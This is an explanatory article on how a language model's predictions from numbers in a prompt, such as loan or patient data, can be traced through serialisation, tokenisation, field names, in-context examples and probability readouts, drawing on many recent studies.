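# Tracing a language model's predictions back to the numbers in its prompt

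## What it means to trace a prediction back to its numbers

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a given piece of text continues. People mostly use these models for writing and conversation, but the text can also contain numbers. A user can enter a loan applicant's income and debts and ask for the probability of default, or enter a patient's test results and ask for the probability of death. This input is called the prompt. Tracing the prediction means finding out how each number in the prompt affected it.

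Recent uses come from credit, medicine and forecasting. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the repayment records of 2,000 credit-card clients and asked how likely each was to default. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 18 clinical variables for each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for the chance of death in hospital. In both studies, a conventional model trained on past cases ranked people by risk better than the language model. In the credit study, a random forest, which pools many decision trees, scored a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen non-defaulter 79% of the time, compared with 73% for a plain logistic regression and 72% for Claude.

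Language models are attractive for prediction because users need no training data of their own. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long cancer patients would live. For several cancer types, its average error was within 10% of that of models built for the task, though it was worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients. They think it is most useful where no trained model exists. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) wrote out simulated series from data centres, power grids, roads and water networks as text, and the best language models forecast them better than specialised forecasting models did.

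The method goes back to 2022. *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) turned table rows into sentences and trained GPT-3 and GPT-J further on them, without changing the networks' design. A few months later, *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) added a question such as "Does this person earn more than 50000 dollars?" to each row and used the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the prediction.

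### The loan row in a logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and it shows what a complete trace looks like. Take an invented loan applicant with an income of 42 thousand, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.31 and two late payments. An equally invented regression for the risk of default multiplies each value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

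logit = −1.0 − 0.02 × 42 + 3 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.09

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into a probability, here 0.52. Anyone can see that income lowers the logit by 0.84, the debt ratio raises it by 0.93 and the late payments raise it by 1.0. With one fewer late payment, the logit would drop by 0.5 to −0.41 and the probability of default to 0.40.

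Even here, the analyst has to choose a scale and a comparison. Removing the second late payment lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.40, and removing the first as well lowers it to 0.29. The two steps are equal in logits (0.5 each) but slightly unequal in probability, so a contribution is hard to interpret without its unit. The comparison matters too. The −0.84 for income compares this applicant with someone who earns nothing. Compared with someone who earns 60 thousand, the same income of 42 thousand *raises* the logit, by 0.02 × 18 = 0.36. The 60 thousand is a reference value, which replaces the applicant's own value when an analyst removes it to measure its contribution. Both choices are explicit, and once the analyst has made them, the arithmetic is exact.

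### The same row in a prompt

Before a language model can process the row, someone has to write it as text, a step known as serialisation. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used a common layout that gives each column's name, a colon and its value, followed by a request for the probability of repayment. In that layout, the loan row becomes "income: 42 thousand, debt-to-income ratio: 0.31, late payments: 2", followed by a question such as "Will this borrower default? Answer Yes or No."

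A field is a number together with its name. The name is now part of the input. A regression would still return 0.52 if its columns were labelled x1, x2 and x3, but Dinh and colleagues found that their models classified more accurately when the text named the columns, especially when common knowledge could make sense of the names. The text also puts the fields in an order, whereas a table stays the same when its columns are shuffled. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024) lists this as one of the defining properties of tabular data.

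Next, software cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter post, gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which comes to eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. A figure like 0.31 can also split, and the split itself affects the prediction. For each token the network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. From this point on, the network represents 42 only through the vectors for the token or tokens that spell it, so there is no quantity 42 to multiply by −0.02.

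The vectors then pass through the layers of the network. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for "42" soon depends on the word "income" before it, and the vector at the end of the prompt depends on the whole prompt. These steps use billions of weights, which are the same whether the prompt contains a loan application or a recipe. None of the weights is specific to income.

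At the end the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. These scores also go by the name of logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. In the newsletter's example "No" gets about 36%. If one keeps only "Yes" and "No" and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, as Hegselmann and colleagues did, the probability of "Yes" works out as

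1 / (1 + e^(−(logit of Yes − logit of No)))

This is the same formula the logistic regression used, with the gap between the two token logits in place of 0.09. But the language model has no equivalent of the line above that formula, the sum with one term for each field. Its last layer has coefficients, but they multiply the entries of an internal vector that combines information from the whole prompt.

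Users can also let the model write its probability in digits, as AlMarri and colleagues and both of the 2026 studies on default and intensive care did. Either way, they need a readout, a rule that turns the model's output into the one number they want explained. Unlike the regression, which gives 0.52 every time, the readout may vary when the same prompt is repeated. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues sent the same prompts three times, a patient's predicted survival time varied with a standard deviation of 0.23 years on average, which is small for their purpose.

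### Where the model learns about loans

What the model does with a late payment depends on more than its weights. A user can also add in-context examples, which are solved cases placed in the prompt before the case in question. Unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further on solved cases, in-context examples don't change the weights. The literature uses "few-shot" for both, as Gardner and colleagues complain, so a reader tracing a prediction to its source has to check which one a paper means.

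In-context examples can change a model's predictions considerably. Datta and Prahallad put twelve examples in each prompt, half of them defaulters. Claude caught 47% of the defaulters when the examples were drawn at random and 35% when they were borderline cases, although the clients, their fields and the instructions were the same. They drew each set of examples only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Kuo and colleagues saw a similar shift when they added examples that were all patients who had died. At a cut-off of 0.5, the share of survivors that ChatGPT classified correctly fell from 56% to 38%. If anything in these systems corresponds to a coefficient, it depends partly on the examples in the prompt.

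The prompt may also contain other people's rows. Datta and Prahallad included 20 clients in each request, and Kuo and colleagues submitted data on all 435 patients at once. Strictly, tracing one patient's probability would require ruling out any influence from the other 434.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, to state the probability of events before a patient's discharge, from a new drug to death. What the model learned from this training is somewhere in its weights, with no list to consult. Tracing a prediction to the patient's record can also be misleading. When the record runs past 16,000 tokens, the system keeps the most recent documentation, so an early test result may have contributed nothing because the model never received it.

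A prediction that comes straight from a language model's network is hard to trace, so some systems have the model write a program instead. *Large Language Models (LLMs) on Tabular Data* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the model runs Python commands on a table and checks the results, for up to five rounds. If such a program produces the prediction, an analyst can look in the code for the coefficient of income.

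### Sensitivity, attribution and mechanism

Tracing a prediction can mean finding out how the answer would change if a value changed, how much each field contributed to the answer, or what computation inside the model used the value. In the regression, one coefficient answers all three questions. The 0.5 for late payments is the change in the prediction for one payment more or fewer, the field contributes 0.5 × 2, and that multiplication is the computation. In a language model, answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

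Sensitivity is the amount by which the readout changes when someone changes one value and holds the rest of the prompt fixed. Measuring it takes a second prompt but no access to the network's interior. Sensitivity describes the model, and may not match how the outcome itself would change. If the readout falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when "late payments: 2" becomes "late payments: 1", the borrower's real risk may have changed by much more or less. Ashok and colleagues could check whether forecasts responded correctly to changed inputs because they had set the relations between inputs and outcomes in their simulated systems. They scored each forecast by how much it improved on repeating the last value. When the future inputs repeated an episode from the past, the improvement was between 48% and 85% for every model they tried, from simple regressions to the newest language models. When the inputs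 went beyond anything in the history, it fell to between −7% and 50%.

Attribution gives each field a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit scoring, describes the usual output as one signed number per feature, in log-odds or in probability. Sensitivities can't serve as these scores, as a small invented case shows. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 if the debt ratio is above 0.30 or there are at least two late payments, and 0.2 otherwise. The loan row meets both conditions. Removing only the late payments leaves the output at 0.8, and so does lowering only the ratio to 0.25. Each field therefore has a sensitivity of zero, yet changing both lowers the output to 0.2, so together they account for 0.6. Shapley values, which average a field's effect over all the orders in which the fields could be added, would give 0.3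 to each.

Attribution in this sense concerns a single case, unlike common tests that measure accuracy across many cases. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5.6 Sol only some categories of information about 1,562 lung-cancer patients. The model did nearly as well with only facts about the state of the disease, such as its stage, as with the full record, with an average error of 2.39 years against 2.35. This shows what information the model needs to be accurate across a hospital's patients, but not which facts moved the estimate for one of them.

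A prediction's mechanism is the computation inside the network that produces it. Two networks could both follow the either-or rule above, one by checking both fields and the other by stopping as soon as it finds two late payments. Their answers would agree on every prompt, and so would any sensitivity or attribution computed from those answers, so telling the networks apart requires looking inside them. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) suggests that this can reveal something. It reports that a separate small model, trained to read a language model's internal vectors, could recover the forecast of the next number in a series before the language model had written a single digit. The result doesn't yet show which of the earlier numbers went into the forecast, or how. Mindful Modeler is more critical of research on mechanisms in general, saying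 it "hasn't delivered", especially for people who only use the models.

### Why single cases need reasons

Which of these questions matters depends on who is asking. In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application must disclose the principal reasons, which requires attribution. This comes from the official interpretation of Regulation B, a federal credit rule, by the consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB. The reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored by a creditor", in words the CFPB has quoted, so a plausible list of things that usually matter for loans would not be enough. An applicant who wants to know what to do before applying again is asking about sensitivity. A model's average error is of little use to a patient who asks "how long do I have?" if her own estimate rests on a mistyped value.

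A lender who looks only at a model's overall error rate can miss its reliance on an irrelevant number. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of loan approval, computed attributions for the individual tokens of its prompts. In some of its examples, the attributions showed the loan's ID number having a marked influence on the output. An ID number should have no bearing on whether someone repays, but attribution methods can be wrong, so this is a warning sign more than a proven fault.

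## What changes when numbers are written as text

The three facts in the loan row can become many different texts. Four common formats look like this:

| Format | The loan row |
|---|---|
| List | - income: 42 thousand<br>- debt-to-income ratio: 0.31<br>- late payments: 2 |
| Short sentences | The income is 42 thousand. The debt-to-income ratio is 0.31. The number of late payments is 2. |
| Prose | An applicant who earns 42 thousand and has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.31 has paid late twice. |
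| JSON | {"income": 42000, "debt_to_income_ratio": 0.31, "late_payments": 2} |

JSON is a notation that programs use to exchange data. A loan officer would learn the same things from any of the four versions, but a language model receives four different inputs. The income is "42 thousand" in three of them and "42000" in the fourth. The prose version gives the number of late payments as the word "twice", so measuring the effect of one fewer late payment requires changing "twice" to "once". It also leaves out the names "income" and "late payments".

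The format can affect whether a model approves a loan. *Accept or Deny?* compared these formats, along with HTML and LaTeX tables, on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, using ten openly available models. No format was best throughout. Without in-context examples, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct did best on the Ghanaian data with prose, while two models fine-tuned on financial text did best on the German data with lists and short sentences. With JSON, all ten models did worse than a plain logistic regression. The format also affected how equally the models treated men and women. On the American data, extra training to follow instructions made Google's Gemma fairer in some formats and more biased in others.

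These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of format. The Ghanaian table has column names such as "xperience" and "educatn", and the study corrected the spelling when it turned the names into running text. A better score for prose may therefore come partly from the corrected spelling. The differences between formats were also modest once the prompts contained a few examples.

### How tokenisers split numbers

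A language model comes with a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and users can't choose how it treats numbers. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) gives the example of 0.1875, which the tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-4o splits into four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". The tokeniser groups the digits after the decimal point from the left, up to three at a time.

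Under that rule, the size of a numerical change is a poor guide to how many tokens it alters. Raising 0.1875 to 0.1876 changes only the last token. Raising 0.1999 to 0.2 is an equally small step, but it replaces "199" and "9" with a single "2". Formatting also affects how the income is split. "42000" would become "420" and "00", while "42,000" would become "42", a comma and "000".

A token doesn't indicate its place value. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, a 2026 proposal for a different tokeniser, notes that standard tokenisers split "100400" into "100" and "400", with nothing to mark the "100" as hundreds of thousands. The network has to infer the place value from the neighbouring tokens. The tokens "187" and "188" also have separate vectors, and the network can learn only through training that they are close in value.

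Other models split numbers differently. According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, while Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma give each digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen, Alibaba's model family, also gives each digit its own token, and cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens improved arithmetic.

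Changing a number in a prompt can also change how many tokens it takes up, depending on the model. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 9, 10, 99 and 100 each take one token in Llama 3, while in Gemma and Qwen, going from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100 adds a token. If an applicant's late payments rise from 9 to 10, the prompt for Llama 3 stays the same length, with one token replaced. The prompt for Gemma gets one token longer, which shifts everything after the number by one position. Part of any change in Gemma's prediction could then come from the number being split into tokens differently, rather than from the tenth late payment.

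### Five changes that leave the data the same

Liu and colleagues tested how much such details affect predictions. They generated their own data, so that no model could have met it in training. Each outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + ε

They drew the weights at random between 0 and 1 and kept them fixed. In one version the inputs came from a normal distribution, and in the other they came from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of large values. They used 4,000 rows for training and 1,000 for testing. A linear regression handles this problem easily, with an average error of 0.08. Always predicting the mean outcome gave an average error of about 1.5 with normal inputs and 1.6 with exponential ones.

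Liu and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o-mini. They either put 10, 20 or 500 solved rows in its prompt or fine-tuned it on all 4,000. With exponential inputs, its average error was 0.87 with ten examples and 0.13 after fine-tuning. It had clearly learned something about the data, though much less from ten examples than a regression learns from 4,000 rows.

They then made five changes, one at a time, none of which should matter to the task:

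- They renamed the inputs from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on.
- They shuffled the order of the inputs, in the same way for every row.
- They rounded the values from 15 decimal places to 10.
- They rewrote the rows from a simple sentence format into JSON.
- They reversed the order of the in-context examples or, for fine-tuning, changed the order of the training rows.

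Their measure of the effect is the change in the average error as a percentage of the original error, ignoring whether it went up or down. With normal inputs, GPT-4o-mini gave these results:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 26% | 28% | 29% | 2% |
| Order of inputs | 3% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Decimal places | 2% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
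| Format | 6% | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| Order of rows | 34% | 26% | 10% | 5% |

The largest effect was with exponential inputs and ten examples, where the new names changed the average error by 82%. The error probably rose, which would put it at about 1.59, no better than predicting the mean for every row. The effects followed no obvious pattern. More examples didn't reliably help, and fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to new names but more sensitive to a new format. Changing both the format and the order of inputs sometimes had a larger effect than the separate changes and sometimes a smaller one.

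Random variation could also explain these effects. Liu and colleagues set GPT-4o-mini to always choose the most probable token, but even then the same prompt can produce slightly different answers. So they ran every set-up a second time, unchanged. For each of the 1,000 test rows, they compared the difference between the two identical runs with the difference caused by the change being tested. On average, the change had the larger effect in all but two set-ups, with a p-value below 0.001. Both exceptions involved the fine-tuned model. The test establishes that the effects are real, but a small p-value over 1,000 rows doesn't mean that a typical prediction changed much.

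Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order helped only in part. With ten examples, reversing them still changed the error by 44%, compared with 69% without the instruction. With 500 examples, the instruction increased the change from 2% to 6%. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) found that the average prediction went up when they sorted the in-context examples from the lowest outcome to the highest, and went down when they sorted them the other way. They suspect that the models were partly continuing the sequence.

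The 82% is not typical of language models. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that gives the same answer each time. The same renaming, with the same ten examples, changed its error by 3%. Across all five changes, the effects ranged from 0.6% to 10%.

Because Llama's weights are public, Liu and colleagues could also look at its attention scores, which set how much each token draws on the others in a layer. They added up the scores from the predicted number's tokens to each example in the prompt. The first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle, a U-shaped pattern. Within each example, the first and last inputs also received more than the others. When the researchers shuffled the inputs, the same positions still received more attention, so the pattern depends on position rather than on the data. They call this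 a plausible explanation for the sensitivity to order. They did not change the attention to see whether the predictions changed too, and researchers disagree about whether attention can serve as an attribution at all.

Even networks designed for tables have some of this problem. TabPFN takes numbers directly, without field names, and is designed so that the order of rows and columns doesn't matter. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, its average error still changed by 0.2% to 3%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shuffled the columns of dozens of real datasets 15 times each. TabPFN's best and worst accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points on a typical dataset and by 8 on the most affected one.

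### Stable accuracy, unstable predictions

A model's average error can stay the same even when its individual predictions change. Suppose two test rows both have a true value of 3, and a model predicts 3 for the first and 4 for the second. After someone reorders the columns, it predicts 4 for the first and 3 for the second. The average error is 0.5 both times, but each prediction has changed by 1.

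Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment itself. With normal inputs and 20 examples, reordering the inputs changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by less than 0.1%, but this was one of the set-ups in which individual predictions moved significantly more than they did between two identical runs. The change in average error is negligible for a bank that wants to know how good its model is, but someone tracing one applicant's prediction can't tell from the average whether a different column order would have changed that prediction.

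*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on 2026 models, and it looks at individual decisions directly. Zhang, Ye and Zha sent 3,481 rows from ten real datasets to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and the older Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested four "decision models", a recent type of language model that returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. Their starting format gave the column names and then a bare list of values. Switching to a list with names, sentences, JSON or a table changed 12% to 21% of each model's decisions. Shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15% to 23%.

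About a third of the row decisions changed under at least one rewrite of the table. The share was 32% for Qwen and 43% for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna's figure includes considerable ordinary variation, because the model ran at a setting that picks answers partly at random. Qwen and Llama ran without that randomness, and changing the format changed about ten times as many of their decisions as resending the identical request.

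Overall scores changed much less. Macro-F1, which measures accuracy with equal weight for each class, changed by less than one point for some models and by up to seven for others. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of the changed decisions were borderline, and that the models got such cases right about as often as wrong. A new format therefore corrects some of them and makes others wrong, so the overall score changes little. The format still made some difference, since the bare list of values was the weakest format for six of the seven models.

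Their experiment doesn't answer every question Liu and colleagues raised. It tested predictions of classes, not numbers, and didn't include renamed columns or converted units, so it doesn't show whether newer models still react to a change like "X0" to "First_Variable".

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. It investigates why language models often do worse than old statistical methods on tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki sent Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables as CSV files, a text format with one row per line and commas between the values. Each message contained both the solved rows and the rows to be predicted, and Claude had no tools for running programs. The main analysis covers 11 datasets, each divided into training and test rows in 25 different ways.

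Claude can usually find the right column in a table written as a long string of text, which is evidence against the popular explanation that poor results come from losing track of the columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested this by adding the correct answer as an extra column, for the test rows as well as the solved ones, so Claude only had to find that column among up to 60 others and copy it. It did so almost perfectly at most table widths. Rounding all values to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the problem isn't long decimals splitting into too many tokens. Asking for fewer predictions per message didn't help either. Adding more columns lowered accuracy.

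These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, partly because the two studies tested different things. Garnelo and Czarnecki showed that Claude can find a value in a CSV file, but they didn't test whether it would make the same prediction from another format, such as JSON. Their columns had numbers for headings, so they didn't test the effect of names either. Both studies tested decimal places, and Liu and colleagues also found fairly small effects with normal inputs, at most 6%.

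The other reason is that Garnelo and Czarnecki measured accuracy, which can stay the same when individual answers change. On their 11 datasets, Claude was right about 64% of the time. If it got 64 of 100 test rows right, and rounding the values made ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, its accuracy would still be 64%, although 20 answers had changed. The precision experiment compared only scores, so it can't show whether anything like this happened. Claude also ran at its default setting, with some randomness, so even an identical message could have produced different answers for some rows.

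A trace is valid only for the exact text that produced the prediction, including the format, the names, the order of the fields and the number of decimals. Anyone who later reconstructs a prompt from the bank's database may be explaining a prediction that the bank never made. Sending the model the same row in a few other formats is an easy way to find out whether the applicant is one of the borderline cases. But a decision that stays the same across formats can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that 17% to 23% of the decision models' classifications were wrong in every format they tried.

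### What field names bring with them

Liu and colleagues used meaningless variable names like "X3". With real names, the model also uses what it learned in training about income, debt and late payments. The prompt doesn't contain this knowledge, but it affects the prediction as much as anything the prompt does contain.

Nafar and colleagues tested how much variable names affect predictions. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict used-car prices, insurance costs and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes. Some prompts used the real names, such as "Mileage", while others called the inputs "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on, and the quantity to be predicted "Output". The models did much better with the real names when given ten in-context examples, but the difference almost disappeared with 100. Real but wrong names, such as "Married" in place of "Smoker Status",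 helped no more than the generic ones. On the admissions data, the names made almost no difference, and Nafar and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seen little data of this kind in training.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models in a much larger study, *Variable names provide priors*. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific datasets and measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the mean. The correct names raised the typical R² by 0.34 with five examples in the prompt, but by only 0.04 with 100. Attaching the right names to the wrong columns cut the 0.34 gain to 0.05, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse than using no names.

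In these datasets the names and the examples support the same predictions, so it is hard to tell which of them the model is following. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from known formulas in which the examples alone could not give the answer. One concerns how far a beam bends under a load, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. In every example the two were equal, so the examples did not show which input was which. The models then had to predict cases in which depth and width differed. They mostly gave each input the role its name implied. When the researchers swapped the two names and left the numbers alone, the model switched to favouring the opposite relation in 69% of the paired tests. When the inputs had neutral names, the models showed no preference.

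Prior knowledge associated with the names can also outweigh the examples. Ma and colleagues replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names, as if width mattered more than depth. They scored the predictions from +1, for following the names, to −1, for following the contradicting examples. With all five examples replaced, the typical score was −0.86 with neutral names but only −0.24 with the real names, so prior knowledge still affected the predictions. Gemini 3 Flash relied heavily on the names, while DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly used them. In one task, on soil strength, the predictions followed the names even when every example contradicted them.

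Ma and colleagues compare this with Bayesian updating, in which someone starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. In four of the five models, the influence of the names declined roughly as Bayesian updating predicts. The researchers caution that this describes the models' behavior and doesn't show that the networks perform such a calculation internally.

In the loan applicant's case, a number's effect can't be cleanly separated from its name. If someone changed "late payments: 2" to "early payments: 2", the regression would still return 0.52, but a language model would probably lower its estimate of the risk because of what it has learned about people who pay early. A large attribution score for late payments may reflect a pattern in the in-context examples, general knowledge about borrowers, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

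Replacing the field names with placeholder labels is one way to measure how much the names contribute, but the labels can affect the prediction too. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) used labels such as "feature_001" and "feature_002" in 24 versions of the prompt that differed only in which field got which label. The measured benefit of the real names varied between versions and sometimes appeared to change sign, although part of this may be noise in the evaluation.

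### Data the model has already seen

A model may also recognise the numbers themselves. Researchers test their methods on a few public datasets, many of which textbooks and websites have reproduced for decades, often with the answers. A model that has memorised such a dataset doesn't need to work anything out from the prompt.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised their datasets before they ran their other experiments. They left all the rows of one class out of each dataset's examples. With the iris dataset, which contains measurements of three species of flower, the prompt showed two species and asked Claude to classify flowers of the third. A method that learns only from the prompt can't give the right answer, because the prompt never shows that label, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude named the missing class almost perfectly for iris and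 a breast-cancer dataset, and to a large extent for datasets on wine and banknotes. The column headings were only numbers, so Claude can't have inferred the answer from field names. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that Claude had memorised these four datasets, and they excluded them from their main analysis.

Claude may have guessed the missing label rather than remembered the dataset. In the main experiments, Claude was told that the labels were whole numbers starting from 0. If it was told the same here, it could have noticed that the new flowers looked unlike both species in the prompt and given them the label that was missing. The conventional methods can't make such a guess because they only choose between labels they have been shown. Such a guess would also work best where the classes are easy to tell apart, as they are in the iris data. Either way, the result shows that Claude used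 something other than a pattern learned from the solved rows.

Nafar and colleagues have weaker evidence that models memorised numbers. When they hid the names, adding a second and third input still improved the predictions, but the size of the improvement had little to do with how informative each input was. They suspect that the extra numbers helped the models recognise rows from their training data. The extra inputs did not improve predictions on the admissions data, which was the least likely to have been in that training data. This explanation is a conjecture because they tested only three datasets.

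Memorisation can't explain all of the models' good results. Six of the 20 datasets that Ma and colleagues used came out after all five models had finished training. On those six, with 100 examples in the prompt, the models still predicted about as well as the best conventional methods.

Memorisation makes published traces harder to interpret. The German loan data in *Accept or Deny?* come from the same public archive as the iris data. If a model recognises an applicant from that table, it may use the values only to identify the row. Changing a value could then alter the prediction by breaking the match, even if that value has no bearing on credit risk. This may not affect every public dataset, since a set of Australian credit applications from the same archive passed Garnelo and Czarnecki's test. A bank's own applicants are unlikely to appear in training data, so for them the hidden input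 is mostly what the model knows about words like "income" and "late payments".

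## Reading a probability out of the model

After fixing the text of the prompt, the analyst still has to choose a readout. An attribution explains only the number this readout returns. With a different readout, the same network can give the loan applicant a different probability, and changing a field can have a different effect on that probability.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put the same 960 questions to Qwen3.8-27B to compare its token probabilities with the probabilities it stated. The questions were about short texts rather than rows of numbers. They came in pairs, one asking whether a label applied and the other whether it did not, so the two probabilities of "yes" should have added up to 1. The token probabilities added up to 0.74 on average, which means the model was too inclined to answer "no", while the stated probabilities added up to 1.05, a slight bias towards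 "yes".

### The probability of an answer token

The simplest token readout compares "Yes" with "No" and ignores everything else. But "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a space in front are different tokens, and the model spreads its probability over all of them. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, an attribution method for tables, warn that attributions become unstable when they depend on only one of these tokens. They add up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean the same class, and then divide by the total over the classes:

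P(default) = (sum over "Yes" tokens) / (sum over "Yes" tokens + sum over "No" tokens)

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the first token of its answer about the loan applicant:

| "Yes" | " Yes" | "yes" | "No" | " No" | "no" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The probabilities of the "Yes" tokens add up to 0.48 and those of the "No" tokens to 0.39, so the probability of default is 0.48 / 0.87 = 0.55. Counting only the plain "Yes" and "No" tokens gives 0.30 / 0.66 = 0.45. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject the applicant in the first case and accept them in the second.

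The choice also affects the attribution. If a change to one field moves 0.10 of the probability from "Yes" to " Yes", the full readout stays at 0.55, while the two-token version falls from 0.45 to 0.36. The two-token version would then attribute an effect to the field when only the space before the answer had changed.

The division can hide how unlikely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" at all. If the probabilities of the "Yes" tokens add up to 0.02 and those of the "No" tokens to 0.01, the formula gives 0.67, even though the model would start its answer with some other word 97% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the total before dividing. It was typically 0.97, but for questions of the form "is the label A or B?" it fell below 0.8 in 30% of cases. A trace that gives the token probability should also give this total.

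All of this requires access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has them, but companies that offer closed models decide how much to reveal. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT's programming interface returned probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens in mid-2025, and Gemini's returned none. Five can be too few if an applicant's risk is very low, because several spellings of "No" and a few unrelated words may fill the list, leaving no "Yes" token to count. These limits change, so the analyst has to check them for the model and date in question.

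The token probability for "Yes" is the probability that the model will answer "Yes", which may differ from the applicant's probability of default even when it is computed correctly. If a model always gave the best single answer, it would answer "No" for every applicant with a 20% risk, and its token probability for "Yes" would be close to 0. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that different ways of training and using language models call for different, sometimes conflicting, output probabilities. It recommends having the model state the probability of an event in its answer rather than reading it from the token probabilities.

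### Probabilities written out as text

Stated probabilities are easy to get from any model, but models tend to repeat the same values for different inputs. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the discharge notes of hospital patients and asked how likely each patient was to be readmitted within 30 days. The model often answered 0.35 or 0.65 for different patients.

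Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, measured the extent of this repetition. They wrote out the measurements of intensive-care patients as text and asked two open models, without any reasoning first, whether each patient would die in hospital:

| Model | Readout | Share of the most common value | Share of the seven most common values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Stated | 37.0% | 75.3% | 55 |
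| gpt-oss-120b | Token | 2.3% | 10.5% | 1,375 |
| Qwen3-14B | Stated | 32.9% | 86.5% | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | Token | 2.3% | 14.0% | 137 |

This makes small effects hard to trace. If the stated probability is 0.35 with two late payments and still 0.35 with one, the second late payment seems to have no effect. At some other value, an equally small change may move the answer to 0.45.

The probabilities of the digits can show differences that rounding hides. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a forecasting system that considers every probability the model might have written and weights each one by the log probability of its token. A simpler version uses plain probabilities as weights. Suppose that with two late payments the model would write 0.35 with probability 0.6, 0.45 with probability 0.3 and 0.25 with probability 0.1. The weighted average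 is 0.37. With one late payment, the three probabilities become 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the average falls to 0.34. The most likely answer is 0.35 in both cases. The weighted average has finer steps than a single stated probability, but it needs the same access to the model as the token probability.

### "Will it happen?" and "Will it not happen?"

A regression that gives a 0.52 probability of default also gives a 0.48 probability of repayment. With a language model, the questions about default and repayment are separate prompts, and *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that the rules of probability don't force the two answers to add up to one.

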